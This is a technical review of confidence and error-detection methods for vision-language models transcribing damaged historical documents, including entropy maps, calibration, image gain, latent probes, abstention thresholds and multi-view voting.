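| | Wrong | Right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Untagged | 30 | 405 | 435 |

Without the tags, any word on this page has a 16% chance of being wrong. With them, a tagged word has a 77% chance and an untagged one about 7%, so someone with limited time should start with the 65 tagged words. Correcting all of them, for instance from a second copy, would reduce the errors on the page from 80 to 30. But one untagged word in 14 would still be wrong, which is far too many for a historian who wants to quote the page or count the names on it.

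The 30 untagged errors are probably worse for the reader than the average error. A well-trained model leaves a word untagged when it estimates that the word is more likely right than wrong, so the untagged errors are mostly plausible mistakes, such as "Maria" for "Marta", that a reader is likely to find plausible too.

### A correct guess has no tag

Even a perfect version of the final model would not show many readers what they want to know, which is where it correctly guessed an illegible word. If the model correctly guesses "Marta", it meets the standard by leaving the name untagged, so the historian gets the right name but can't tell that it was illegible on this page. An editor following Leiden would put the middle letters in brackets or print dots, because an edition has to show what the object supports. A correct guess is good enough for a search index, but it misleads a scholar who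 wants to use this account book to check the duplicate, because the name seems to come from two sources when it comes from only one.

The tags also depend on the model that produced them. A more accurate model should tag fewer words on the same page, so an archive can't use the number of tags to decide which pages need conservation. If the archive changes models, it has to generate new tags.

On the other hand, Guan and colleagues' cold start tags any error, including those that have nothing to do with damage. On the Berrutti microfilm, models replaced names that were legible, and tags for human legibility, like those in KIE-HVQA, would leave such words unmarked even if the model applied them correctly. A reader who follows a cold-start tag to the scan may find a readable word and can correct the transcription at once.

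### Artificial damage and real pages

Blur-OCR doesn't show how well this works in an archive. *PreP-OCR*, an earlier system from the same group (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used similar artificial pages for nearly the opposite purpose. The researchers rendered plain text in varied fonts and layouts, then damaged the images with a series of operations in random order. They used the pairs of clean and damaged pages to train one model to restore the image and a second to correct the transcription afterwards. Artificial damage gives researchers as many examples as they want, but the model learns only from the kinds of damage they programmed.

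Real scans lead to other failures. In their tests on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that VLMs sometimes added markup that wasn't on the page. This is awkward for a method that uses tags to mark doubtful words, since a broken tag gives no usable warning. Attempts to change the models' behaviour during transcription often had opposite effects in the two languages. Those attempts involved no retraining, so they don't test Guan and colleagues' method, but the results are a reason to check the tags separately in each language.

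The choice of books may also inflate the model's results. Project Gutenberg's texts are common in language models' training data, so Qwen may have seen many of these sentences before. It could then correctly fill in a blurred word from memory and rightly leave it untagged. It couldn't do this with an unpublished police report or household account. It would guess wrong more often there, and because it learned from novels when a guess is safe, it could badly misjudge which words to tag.

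On cleaner pages, needless tags could outnumber useful ones, as with KIE-HVQA. If the model made only ten errors on a 500-word page and tagged at the same rates as before, roughly three quarters of its tags would be needless. The real share may well be lower, because the model should doubt fewer words when the text is sharp.

An archive could reduce most of these problems by training the model on its own material. The method needs only images and correct text, and many archives already have thousands of pages that experts or volunteers have transcribed. The model would learn from the archive's own handwriting, stains and scanning faults. But wherever the transcriber typed "[illegible]", there is no correct text to check the model's guess against. Unless a second copy survives, those passages would have to stay out of the training data, and the model would get no practice on the damage that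 made them unreadable to people.

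## Entropy maps of GPT transcriptions: token probabilities as a confidence signal

Guan and colleagues used thousands of worked examples and a round of reinforcement learning to teach a model to tag its doubtful words. Token probabilities can signal doubt without that training, because every VLM already gives each possible token a probability before it writes one. The model that wrote "Maria" in the account book gave that name a probability of 0.7 and "Marta" 0.2, but the transcription leaves those numbers out. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (Kaltchenko, 2025) colours the stretches of a GPT-4o transcription where the probability was split among several tokens, so that a proofreader can start there.

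### From probabilities to a map

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is split:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. The unit is the bit. If one token has all the probability, H is zero.

| Probabilities | Entropy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.14 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit |
| "Maria" 0.7, "Marta" 0.2, everything else 0.1 | 1.16 bits |

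The stained name has higher entropy than an even choice between two tokens, even though its most likely token leads by a wide margin, because a third token is also possible.

OpenAI's interface doesn't return all the probabilities, so Kaltchenko asked for the five or ten likeliest tokens at each step and treated all the others as a single token, as in the last row of the table. Any error from this grouping makes the entropy too low. If the 0.1 for "everything else" were spread evenly over 100 names, the true entropy would be about 0.66 bits higher.

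The next step is to average the entropy over a sliding window of ten tokens, which moves one token at a time. A one-token window split a single mistake into several spots, and a 20-token window merged unrelated problems. Including neighbouring words also makes sense because Lee and colleagues found that when they altered about 5% of the characters in a text, VLMs made more mistakes on the unaltered words too.

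Averaging suits formulas, where one misread bracket can upset everything after it, but it suits names less well. If "Maria" is the only doubtful token in a window of ten, the window's average entropy is 0.12 bits. A window of ten tokens that each have a 98/2 split averages 0.14 bits, so it would rank higher, even though "Maria" is more likely to be wrong than any of those tokens.

### Thirty-six images

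Kaltchenko tested the method on 12 pages of mathematical preprints, each rendered at 72, 150 and 300 dots per inch, for a total of 36 images. GPT-4o transcribed them into LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and the software coloured the three windows with the highest average entropy in each transcription. Three graduate students in computer science then compared the transcriptions with the original pages. A token counted as an error if any of them marked it.

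The paper reports that the "vast majority" of the errors fell inside the coloured windows. Typical errors were minus signs transcribed as tildes, unmatched brackets, Greek letters read as English ones and subscripts missing their underscore. Sharp images had far fewer high-entropy windows, typically at least 80% fewer at 300 dots per inch. Some coloured windows were false alarms, often in the punctuation around formulas.

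Each transcription had 200 to 600 tokens, so three windows cover at most 30 of them, or between 5% and 15% of the text. Finding most of the errors in so little text would be a very good result. But Kaltchenko gives no count, precision or recall, and the design favours the method. The students saw the colours while looking for errors and repeatedly skipped the uncoloured text, so they were less likely to notice errors there. The share of errors inside the windows therefore probably looks higher than it was. Marking the errors before adding the colours would have avoided this.

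The number of windows is also fixed at three, whether a transcription is perfect or has 40 scattered errors. On Blur-OCR, where a program identified every error, the entropy baseline had an F1 of 0.410, far below that of the trained tags.

Entropy also measures something different from the tags discussed so far. KIE-HVQA's tags depend on what a person could read, and Blur-OCR's depend on whether the model is wrong. Entropy is high whenever several tokens could come next, whatever the reason. If a model is equally likely to write the apostrophe in "days'" as a straight mark or a curly one, the entropy is 1 bit, even though the ink is clear. There is often more than one correct way to code a formula in LaTeX, which may explain some of the false alarms.

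An error can also lower the entropy of later errors. Suppose "M…a Holm" appears again further down the page, under another stain. The transcription already contains "Maria Holm", which makes "Maria" more likely the second time. The map would show lower entropy for the second "Maria" than for the first, even though the name is no easier to read.

### Calibration and ranking

A proofreader can use the map as long as errors tend to have higher entropy than correct readings. The scoring rule with a penalty c also requires the scores to be calibrated, because it compares a probability with a fixed threshold.

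The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the readings into groups with similar confidence scores, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, giving large groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (readings in the group / all readings) × |share right − average score|

Suppose a model gives 1,000 words a score of 0.95 and 880 of them are right. The gap is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07. If the same model gives another 3,000 words a score of 0.99 and 2,940 are right, that gap is 0.01, and the ECE for all 4,000 words is

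0.25 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.025

This looks small, but someone who trusted the scores on the first 1,000 words would expect 50 errors and get 120.

Scores can be well calibrated but useless for finding errors. If 84% of the words on a page are right and a program gives every word a score of 0.84, the ECE is zero, but a proofreader can't use the scores to decide where to look. Scores can also separate right from wrong words perfectly but be badly calibrated. If a program gives every correct word 0.99 and every wrong word 0.98, anyone who reads 0.98 as a probability would accept all the errors. An archive with a few hours of volunteer time needs a good ranking, while the pharmacist, who wants to accept a dose only when it is more than 99% certain, needs calibration.

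### Scores from traditional engines and handwriting recognisers

Traditional engines also produce confidence scores, which tend to be too high. In *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library*, Tarride, Schneider and colleagues (2024) added scores to PyLaia, a program that reads handwriting line by line and is available in the transcription platform Transkribus. PyLaia misread about 8% of the characters in a collection of Norwegian letters and diaries, but most lines scored between 0.97 and 0.99, which is far too narrow a range for that error rate.

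The researchers compared several ways of calculating the score on those letters. Averaging the highest probability at each position, after removing blanks and repeats, gave a rank correlation of 0.60 with line accuracy, compared with 0.32 for entropy. Part of that gap arises because the entropy figure includes blanks, but averaging the highest probability still gave 0.52 with the blanks left in. Entropy therefore isn't necessarily the best score to calculate from the same probabilities.

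To spread the scores out, Tarride and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the raw values behind the probabilities by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, odds of 49 to 1 become their square root, 7 to 1, so probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 become 0.875 and 0.125. The best T for each of 12 collections was between 1.5 and 4. After scaling, the scores followed accuracy more closely in every collection, most of all in marriage records from Barcelona cathedral, where the linear correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.71.

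Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the candidates, and Tarride and colleagues note that it doesn't improve the rank correlation. It can help an archive estimate more accurately how many errors to expect in a batch, but volunteers would still check the same lines first.

Correcting the confidence scores of single characters can also make the scores of whole words worse. *On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models* reports this for one common type of recogniser, the software that reads signs and labels in photographs. The recognisers it covers were consistently overconfident. Word scores could get worse if character errors tend to occur together. Five letters that are each right 98% of the time give a word score of 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, if their errors are independent. But if the recogniser makes errors by swapping one whole word for another, up to 98% of the words could be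 right. An archive that wants to rely on word scores therefore has to test them on whole words.

*Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) measured how many errors token probabilities can catch in transcriptions of historical handwriting. The researchers trained a recogniser on 18th- and 19th-century Nepali documents and flagged a token if the probability of the recogniser's second choice, divided by that of its first, was above 0.034. That threshold gave the best F1, which was only 0.306, with a precision of 0.363 and a recall of 0.264. In a breakdown of 941 wrong tokens, 236 were flagged. For 127 of those, the right token was among the model's top three, so a proofreader could have picked it from a short list.

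The other 705 errors, three quarters of the total, went unflagged because the recogniser's second choice was less than about a 29th as likely as its first. So when the recogniser was wrong, it usually gave no alternative much probability. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors, but nearly two thirds of the flagged tokens were correct even at the current threshold.

These scores come from material like the training data, and calibration can be much worse on unfamiliar material. In *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024) trained eight handwriting recognisers on one collection at a time and tested them on others, in five languages. Average CER was between 5% and 10% on the training collection and between 37% and 54% on a new one, even with the best choice of training collection. Calibration error on a new collection correlated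 with how much its text differed from the training text (0.52), and recognisers that were poorly calibrated on their training collection tended to be poorly calibrated on others too.

*Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) tested a model on a related task, identifying the type of script in small patches of a manuscript page. Expected calibration error was 0.065 when the test pages came from manuscripts that had also supplied training pages, and 0.444 on manuscripts the model had never seen. In the group with the highest scores, average confidence fell only from 0.997 to 0.990, while accuracy fell from 96% to 54%. An archive that tests a text-recognition model on unused pages from the volumes it was trained on could similarly overestimate how reliable the confidence scores will be on the rest of its collection.

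### When the sentence supplies the certainty

Token probabilities combine evidence from the image with the model's language prior, and a high value can come from either. This is a more serious weakness than poor calibration.

Suppose that nearly every entry in the account book is for washing, and a new stain hides the last word of one line. The model might give "washing" a probability of 0.97, with an entropy of about 0.2 bits or a little more. It might also give 0.97 to "Holm" on the same line, because the letters are sharp. The two words would look alike on the map. If the household had paid for mending that day, "washing" would be wrong, but the map would show almost no uncertainty there.

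The mistakes VLMs make suggest that this matters, because many are real words, the kind of error a language prior can make probable. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) counted how often a wrong letter turned a word into another real word. For general VLMs reading English handwriting, the share was 57%, compared with 14% for random letter errors of the same size. In German print, it was 30% compared with 3%. Traditional engines stayed close to chance, at 4% compared with 5% in German print.

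Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the image's contribution directly in their study of printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. They gave a model its own finished transcription and calculated the probability of every token twice, once with the page image and once without it. The earlier text and the instruction stayed the same. The difference is the image gain:

gain = log P(token | image, prompt, earlier text) − log P(token | prompt, earlier text)

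In the invented line, "Holm" might have a probability of 0.001 without the image and 0.97 with it, a gain of about 6.9 in natural log probability. The hidden "washing" might go from 0.96 to 0.97, a gain of 0.01.

The researchers sorted the tokens by type of mistake. In the table below, "variant" means the right base letter with, for example, the wrong accent. "Latin letter" means a Latin character in place of a Greek or Arabic one, and "other word" means a different word in the same script. The numbers are median gains.

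| Language and model | Other word | Variant | Correct | Latin letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greek, olmOCR-2-7B | 0.17 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 5.67 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.97 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 5.14 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.04 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 4.10 |
| Arabic, olmOCR-2-7B | 3.53 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 0.16 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.50 | 3.46 | 4.12 | 1.41 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.48 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 0.19 |

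When olmOCR wrote a wrong Greek word, the typical gain was only 0.17. If the logarithms are natural, the image made that token about 1.2 times as likely as it was without the image, which is what we should expect if the model was guessing from context. When Qwen3-VL-8B made the same kind of mistake, the gain was 1.97, or about sevenfold, so the image had pushed it towards the wrong word. Comparisons within each page support this contrast, since wrong words had a lower gain than variants for olmOCR and a higher gain for Qwen3-VL-8B. The smaller Qwen showed no clear difference. A fluent wrong word therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the page.

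In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than variants in all three models. But Karamolegkou and colleagues treat this result as descriptive only, and the overall levels in the two languages differ too much to compare.

Historians can't rely on image gain to find which words were read from the ink, although it is close to the Leiden rule for dots, which also depends on what a reader could tell without the context. The correct Greek tokens have low gains too, with a median of 0.45 for Qwen3-VL-8B, because most of them are easy to predict and the image adds little even where the print is sharp. In the account book, a clear "washing" would have a gain of about 0.04 if the image raised its probability from 0.96 to nearly 1. The hidden one has a gain of 0.01, and no sensible threshold would separate the two.

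What matters for the clear word is whether the model would have followed the ink if it had said something else. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this with artificial pages on which they had scrambled the text, so that the correct transcription was nonsense. Shuffling whole words did little harm. The median rise in CER was at most 0.62 percentage points for VLMs in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. Scrambling the letters within words did much more:

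| Median rise in CER, in percentage points | Greek | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five VLMs | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |
| Two traditional engines | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

On legible pages, the models seem to rely more on their knowledge of words than on the meaning of the sentence. The researchers add that VLMs may have more trouble reading unfamiliar strings of letters, which would raise the error rate even if the models weren't changing them into real words. The pages also had no stains, and where a word is missing altogether, a model has only the rest of the sentence to work from.

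A method called M3ID uses something close to the image gain while the model is writing, favouring tokens that the image supports. Subtracting the language prior in this way removes good guesses as well as bad ones. M3ID lowered the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.06 and 1.73 points in Greek, but raised it by 7.76 and 2.91 points in Arabic.

### Commercial models that hide their probabilities

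Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can see its token probabilities, which Gardella and colleagues say still need to be explored as a possible source of uncertainty estimates. An open model also exposes its internal activity, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses to decide when to abstain. Image gain is harder to get, even with an open model. Karamolegkou and colleagues could calculate it for only three of their five VLMs because the software for the other two did not allow a valid comparison without the image.

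Commercial models give less access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a program can't request them while a model's reasoning mode is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models in the guide. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message with the same rule for the GPT-5 series.

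Kaltchenko's method therefore works with GPT-4o but not with the OpenAI models an archive would now choose for accuracy. Even if those models exposed their token probabilities, the values might not help much. A reasoning model may choose "Maria" in its hidden reasoning and then copy the name into the transcription. It would probably give the copied token a probability close to 1, however much doubt it had expressed in its reasoning.

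### Asking the model how sure it is

Without token probabilities, a user can still ask the model to state its confidence, as in "90% sure". Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested this with GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They asked questions about photographs and degraded the images in five steps with noise, blur or heavy compression. Asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly found an ear tag, with 95% confidence. With moderate noise, it found nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

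The models were overconfident in most experiments, and ECE grew as the images got worse. On 36 easy questions, the increase was clear for noise but very small for blur and compression, while on 29 hard ones it was clear for all three. Accuracy fell, and stated confidence didn't fall enough to match. The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was very bad, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left those cases out of the calibration scores. They found some signs that refusing helped, since GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images most often and had the lowest ECE on them.

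None of the questions asked for a transcription, the models are now old, and the hard set has so few questions that one answer shifts its accuracy by more than three percentage points. Still, the direction of the result is a bad sign for damaged documents, where readers most need the warning.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two on clean and degraded versions of 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition, while SmolVLM usually gave no number.

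Ferdous measured ranking with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On clean photos, Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and its token probability 0.92, although the two had similar calibration. Qwen made only one error on the 100 clean photos, so this is weak evidence. Strong glare gives a better test because it produced 13 errors, and there the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability.

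Both signals failed in very dark photos. Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random choice, but its stated confidence dropped by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. The AUROC of the token probability fell to 0.62, with a margin of error that included 0.5. Temperature scaling made calibration in the dark photos worse, raising ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous had fitted it to clean photos, where a stated confidence of about 0.90 was too low, so it raised the scores. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. An archive could check its microfilm the same way and send the worst frames straight to a person.

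Training may improve stated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to output two confidence scores, one for visual perception and one for reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. Scores of 0.2 for reading the stained name and 0.9 for reasoning about the likely name would combine to 0.33, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary average. The separate scores would be more useful to a historian than the combined one because they show whether the model read a name from the page or inferred it. The scores would have to be accurate, though, and Qwen's token probabilities for the dark photos gave little sign that the model had almost no visual information.

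## Latent representation probes: detecting misreadings inside the model

Token probabilities and stated confidence both appear at the end of a VLM's calculation. Before that, the image and text pass through dozens of layers as long lists of numbers, which may contain signs of a misreading that the output doesn't show. Latent representation probing (LRP), a method from November 2025, looks for such signs in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B.

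In the tests, the models gave short answers to questions about text in images and videos and did not transcribe pages. LRP either returned the whole answer or withheld it. The paper's example of a dangerous error is a speed limit of 50 misread as 60.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns from the internal activity of a larger model, which stays unchanged. Training and use take four steps:

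1. The VLM answers questions with known answers.
2. Software records the internal activity and labels each answer right or wrong.
3. The probe learns to predict the label from the activity.
4. For a new question, the software withholds the answer if the probe predicts an error.

Suppose the VLM gives "Maria" a probability of 0.97 because the account book mentions several other Marias. The token probability is too high to suggest a misreading, but a probe could still flag the name if earlier misreadings of hidden words produced a similar pattern inside the model.

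The latent representation probes used two kinds of activity inside the model, hidden states and attention weights. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, including image tokens. Some probes took in all the layers at once, and one used only the attention paid to the image. In another design, each layer had its own probe and a majority vote decided the result.

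The questions came from four datasets, each split into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The largest, OCRBench v2, has 10,000 questions. HierText has 1,612 and is the closest to transcription, because each correct answer is an exact word, line or paragraph from the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the HierText questions and then altered some of them to ask about text that doesn't exist.

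### An instruction that almost never worked

The main score is abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either returned a right answer or withheld a wrong one. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-state probes, majority vote | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Probe on attention to the image | 0.721 | 0.737 (no video) |
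| Second VLM trained as a judge | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Self-consistency | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 0.427 | 0.504 |

Self-consistency means asking the same question several times and withholding the answer if the replies disagree too much.

With the instruction, Qwen scored a perfect 1.000 on all four datasets on another measure, abstention precision, which is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. But on each dataset, its abstention accuracy was identical to its accuracy on the questions it answered (both were 0.418 on OCRBench v2, for example). With perfect precision, the two can match only if the model withheld almost nothing. Gemma did slightly better, but the same arithmetic implies that it never abstained on more than about 7% of a dataset.

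The trained judge failed in the opposite way on one dataset of outdoor videos, where it withheld nearly all of Qwen's answers. Its perfect accuracy on the answers it returned is therefore just as uninformative.

The published scores also make it possible to work out how many questions each method answered. This is Qwen on OCRBench v2:

| Method | Share answered | Right, of those answered | Abstention accuracy |
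| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | about 100% | 41.8% | 0.418 |
| Stated confidence | 29% | 56.0% | 0.592 |
| Token probability | 23% | 73.2% | 0.665 |
| Self-consistency | 16% | 86.8% | 0.677 |
| Trained judge | 41% | 75.5% | 0.768 |
| Hidden-state probes | 41% | 78.1% | 0.789 |

Without the instruction, Qwen got about 44% of these questions right, so a program that never answered would have an abstention accuracy of 0.56, and stated confidence does barely better. The probes returned nearly twice as many answers as token probability did, and a smaller share were wrong (22% against 27%). This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information the token probabilities don't.

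The averages make the probes look slightly better than they are. On Gemma, the hidden-state vote and self-consistency are nearly tied across the three image datasets, at 0.753 and 0.750. On HierText, the dataset most like transcription, the probes were not the best method for either model. The judge beat them on Qwen, 0.749 to 0.709, and self-consistency beat them on Gemma, 0.771 to 0.721. The Qwen comparison on SeedBench-2-Plus, a dataset of text-heavy images, is also uneven. Judging by the scores, the model's underlying accuracy was about 50% in the runs for the untrained methods and 58% in those for the trained ones.

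The LRP researchers attributed the instruction's failure to small models' inability to reflect on their own answers. Newer results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open models and three commercial ones with questions about ordinary photographs. Half the questions couldn't be answered from the image. Without any hint that they could decline, the open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial ones on 16.3%. When the prompt asked only whether the question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 94.9%.

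He and Chen also found that one late layer of a small Qwen model separated the two kinds of question well (AUROC 0.90) while the model was answering directly. They suspect that training rewards answers so heavily that this signal has little effect on the output, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring.

An archive could use the same method by asking whether a word is readable before asking what it says. But this would probably mark many readable words as illegible, since the commercial models wrongly called almost a third of the answerable questions unanswerable. Nobody in that study tested the method on damaged pages.

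### Which layer, and which dataset

On three of the four datasets, LRP's single-layer probes were most accurate in the middle of the model, around layers 15 to 20 for Qwen and 20 to 30 for Gemma. The researchers attribute this to the training that makes a model helpful, which they say damages its calibration near the output. On OCRBench v2, the dataset with the most training examples, most layers worked about equally well.

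Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, got a different result with eight VLMs, including the same two. They trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be invented. For seven of the eight models, a probe on the last layer had an AUROC of about 0.90 or higher (0.92 for Qwen and 0.93 for Gemma). Two thirds of their questions needed only a yes or no, and few were about reading text, so the best layer may depend on the task. They also mixed six benchmarks in both training and testing. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by recognising which benchmark a question came from and how hard that benchmark usually was.

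An archive's pages would differ from anything the probe had seen in training. The LRP researchers tested this kind of mismatch by training on one dataset and testing on the other three. Self-consistency, which used the training dataset only to set its cut-off, ranked first or tied for first in six of the eight combinations of model and training set. The probes won only when they had trained on OCRBench v2, the largest and most varied set. With Qwen, a hidden-state vote trained on SeedBench-2-Plus averaged 0.537 on the other three datasets, which is worse than never answering.

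*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same weakness in language models without vision, where detectors performed close to chance outside their training data. A method by He and Chen turns the internal signal into an explicit decision to answer or abstain. It classified 87% of questions correctly on their own benchmark but only 54% and 55% on two others.

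The probes coped with new kinds of damage to familiar images. After training them on HierText, the researchers covered text with white boxes, added noise, changed the questions or put a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the answer. The hidden-state vote scored higher than it had on the original images in seven of eight cases. The white boxes are the closest thing in the study to a stain, but hiding text also makes more of the answers wrong, so a probe could score well here just by withholding more answers.

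Artificial damage can also give the answer away. One benchmark that He and Chen examined made table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a probe could identify those images with over 99% accuracy without seeing the question. Probes trained on text hidden by neat white boxes might likewise learn to detect the boxes rather than illegible text.

Self-consistency is therefore the safer choice for an archive unless the archive has plenty of its own checked pages. It requires several runs for each question, whereas a probe adds almost no computation to a single run, but a probe works only with an open model.

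### Choosing a threshold

A probe, a token probability and a vote between repeated answers all produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before a reading goes into the transcription. That cut-off is the threshold, t. Two quantities describe its effect, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines them for OCR:

coverage(t) = share of readings with a score of at least t

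risk(t) = average error among the readings with a score of at least t

If each reading is either right or wrong, risk is the error rate in the text the reader receives. Neither risk nor coverage, the share of the text returned, is enough on its own to judge a system. A system with a risk of 1% may have returned only the easiest tenth of the text.

Suppose an archive checks 1,000 words from its account books and finds that 100 are wrong. Of the 600 words that score at least 0.95, 6 are wrong. Of the 250 that score from 0.80 up to 0.95, 20 are wrong. Of the 100 that score from 0.50 up to 0.80, 34 are wrong, and of the 50 that score below 0.50, 40 are wrong.

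| Threshold | Coverage | Errors returned | Risk | Right words withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 95% | 60 | 6.3% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 26 | 3.1% | 76 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 306 |

The first increase in the threshold removes 40 errors and withholds only 10 right words. The last removes 20 errors but withholds 230 right words, so it is worthwhile only if the scoring rule's penalty c, the harm of a wrong word relative to the benefit of a right one, is above 11.5. The threshold should be 0.80 or below for the search index, while the pharmacist would need one above 0.95.

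The scores in this example don't have to be calibrated, because the archive measured the error rate above each threshold itself.

*Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model to automatically transcribe* (2021) describes a project that made this choice for 2.3 million images of handwritten three-digit occupation codes. People checked a code if the model's confidence in any digit was below 0.65. They checked 68,000 images, or 2.93%, and the estimated accuracy was 97%. The researchers stopped there because errors took much more work to find after the first 3% or 4%.

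A threshold can also miss its target risk on new documents. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested this on fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the OCR text of receipts. With a target risk of 10%, the actual risk was 12.7% when the same fields were used to train the score and set the threshold. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the risk to 9.2%, but coverage fell from 41.6% to 26.6%.

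Errors also cluster, so a receipt with one misread field often has others. Gurram estimates that this roughly halves the evidence in a sample. An archive would learn much less about its collection from checking 1,000 words in two badly stained volumes than from checking 1,000 words across 100 volumes.

### Five views of the same word

In March 2026, another group of researchers applied selective release to OCR with the Geometric Risk Controller (GRC). It needs no access to the model's internals, so it can work with a commercial VLM. The software makes several geometrically altered copies of a small image of text, a group of changes that includes tilting and resizing, and has the VLM read each one. It then applies this rule:

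1. Discard readings whose length or form doesn't suit the image, such as a sentence from a crop that has room for one word.
2. Count how many of the remaining views give each reading.
3. Return a reading if it is the only one with enough votes and the readings don't vary too much. Otherwise return nothing.

The main tests used five views, and a reading needed three votes. The images came from the test sets IIIT5K and ICDAR13 and were single words and short pieces of text from photographs. The researchers also compared GRC with an ordinary confidence threshold that returned about the same share of the words.

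| Model and test set | GRC coverage | CER, all readings | CER, confidence threshold | CER, GRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Phi3, IIIT5K | 89.5% | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-Phi3, ICDAR13 | 89.0% | 147.4% | 82.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3, IIIT5K | 94.9% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3, ICDAR13 | 93.0% | 20.1% | 22.5% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR, IIIT5K | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| GLM-OCR, ICDAR13 | 96.2% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

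The large gains for LLaVA-Phi3 come largely from stopping runaway output. In the worst 1% of its readings on IIIT5K, the CER was above 3,000%, so the model had written at least 30 times too much. A simple length limit would catch many of those readings. Gemma is more interesting because the confidence threshold evidently withheld the wrong words. It left Gemma's CER slightly higher than before, while GRC cut it by half or more.

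GLM-OCR, a specialised OCR model, is closest to what an archive would use, and it gained least. Assuming that GRC returned the model's original reading for the other words, the withheld words on IIIT5K must have had an average CER of about 58% to produce these figures, so the rule still found words that the model had read much less accurately than average.

Five views took 4.5 times as long as one, and seven took 6.3 times as long for almost no benefit. Requiring all five views to agree cut LLaVA-Phi3's coverage on IIIT5K from 89.5% to 67.7%, and GLM-OCR's from 95.7% to 90.5%. The researchers suggest keeping the method for doubtful or important crops, which in an archive would be mainly names and dates.

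The rule favors stable readings, even if they are guesses. A model that writes "Maria" because the name is common will probably write it again when the software tilts the image. All five views would agree, and the guess would go into the transcription with apparent support. The tests hardly covered this problem because they had no stained or torn pages, and the short images gave the models little surrounding text to guess from.

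Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found repeated errors of this kind on invoices and order forms. When they asked each of two VLMs for the same fields five times, many mistakes came back identical. With a target risk of 10%, the system could approve at most 0.4% of the fields using self-consistency and at most 7.0% using stated confidence. When the researchers added outside evidence, it approved 49% to 72%. The evidence included whether a traditional OCR reading matched, whether the value was in its usual place on the form, whether a second VLM agreed, and whether the amounts added up.

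Some of this would apply to an account book, where the payments in a column should add up to the total at the bottom, but no similar check would confirm a laundress's name.

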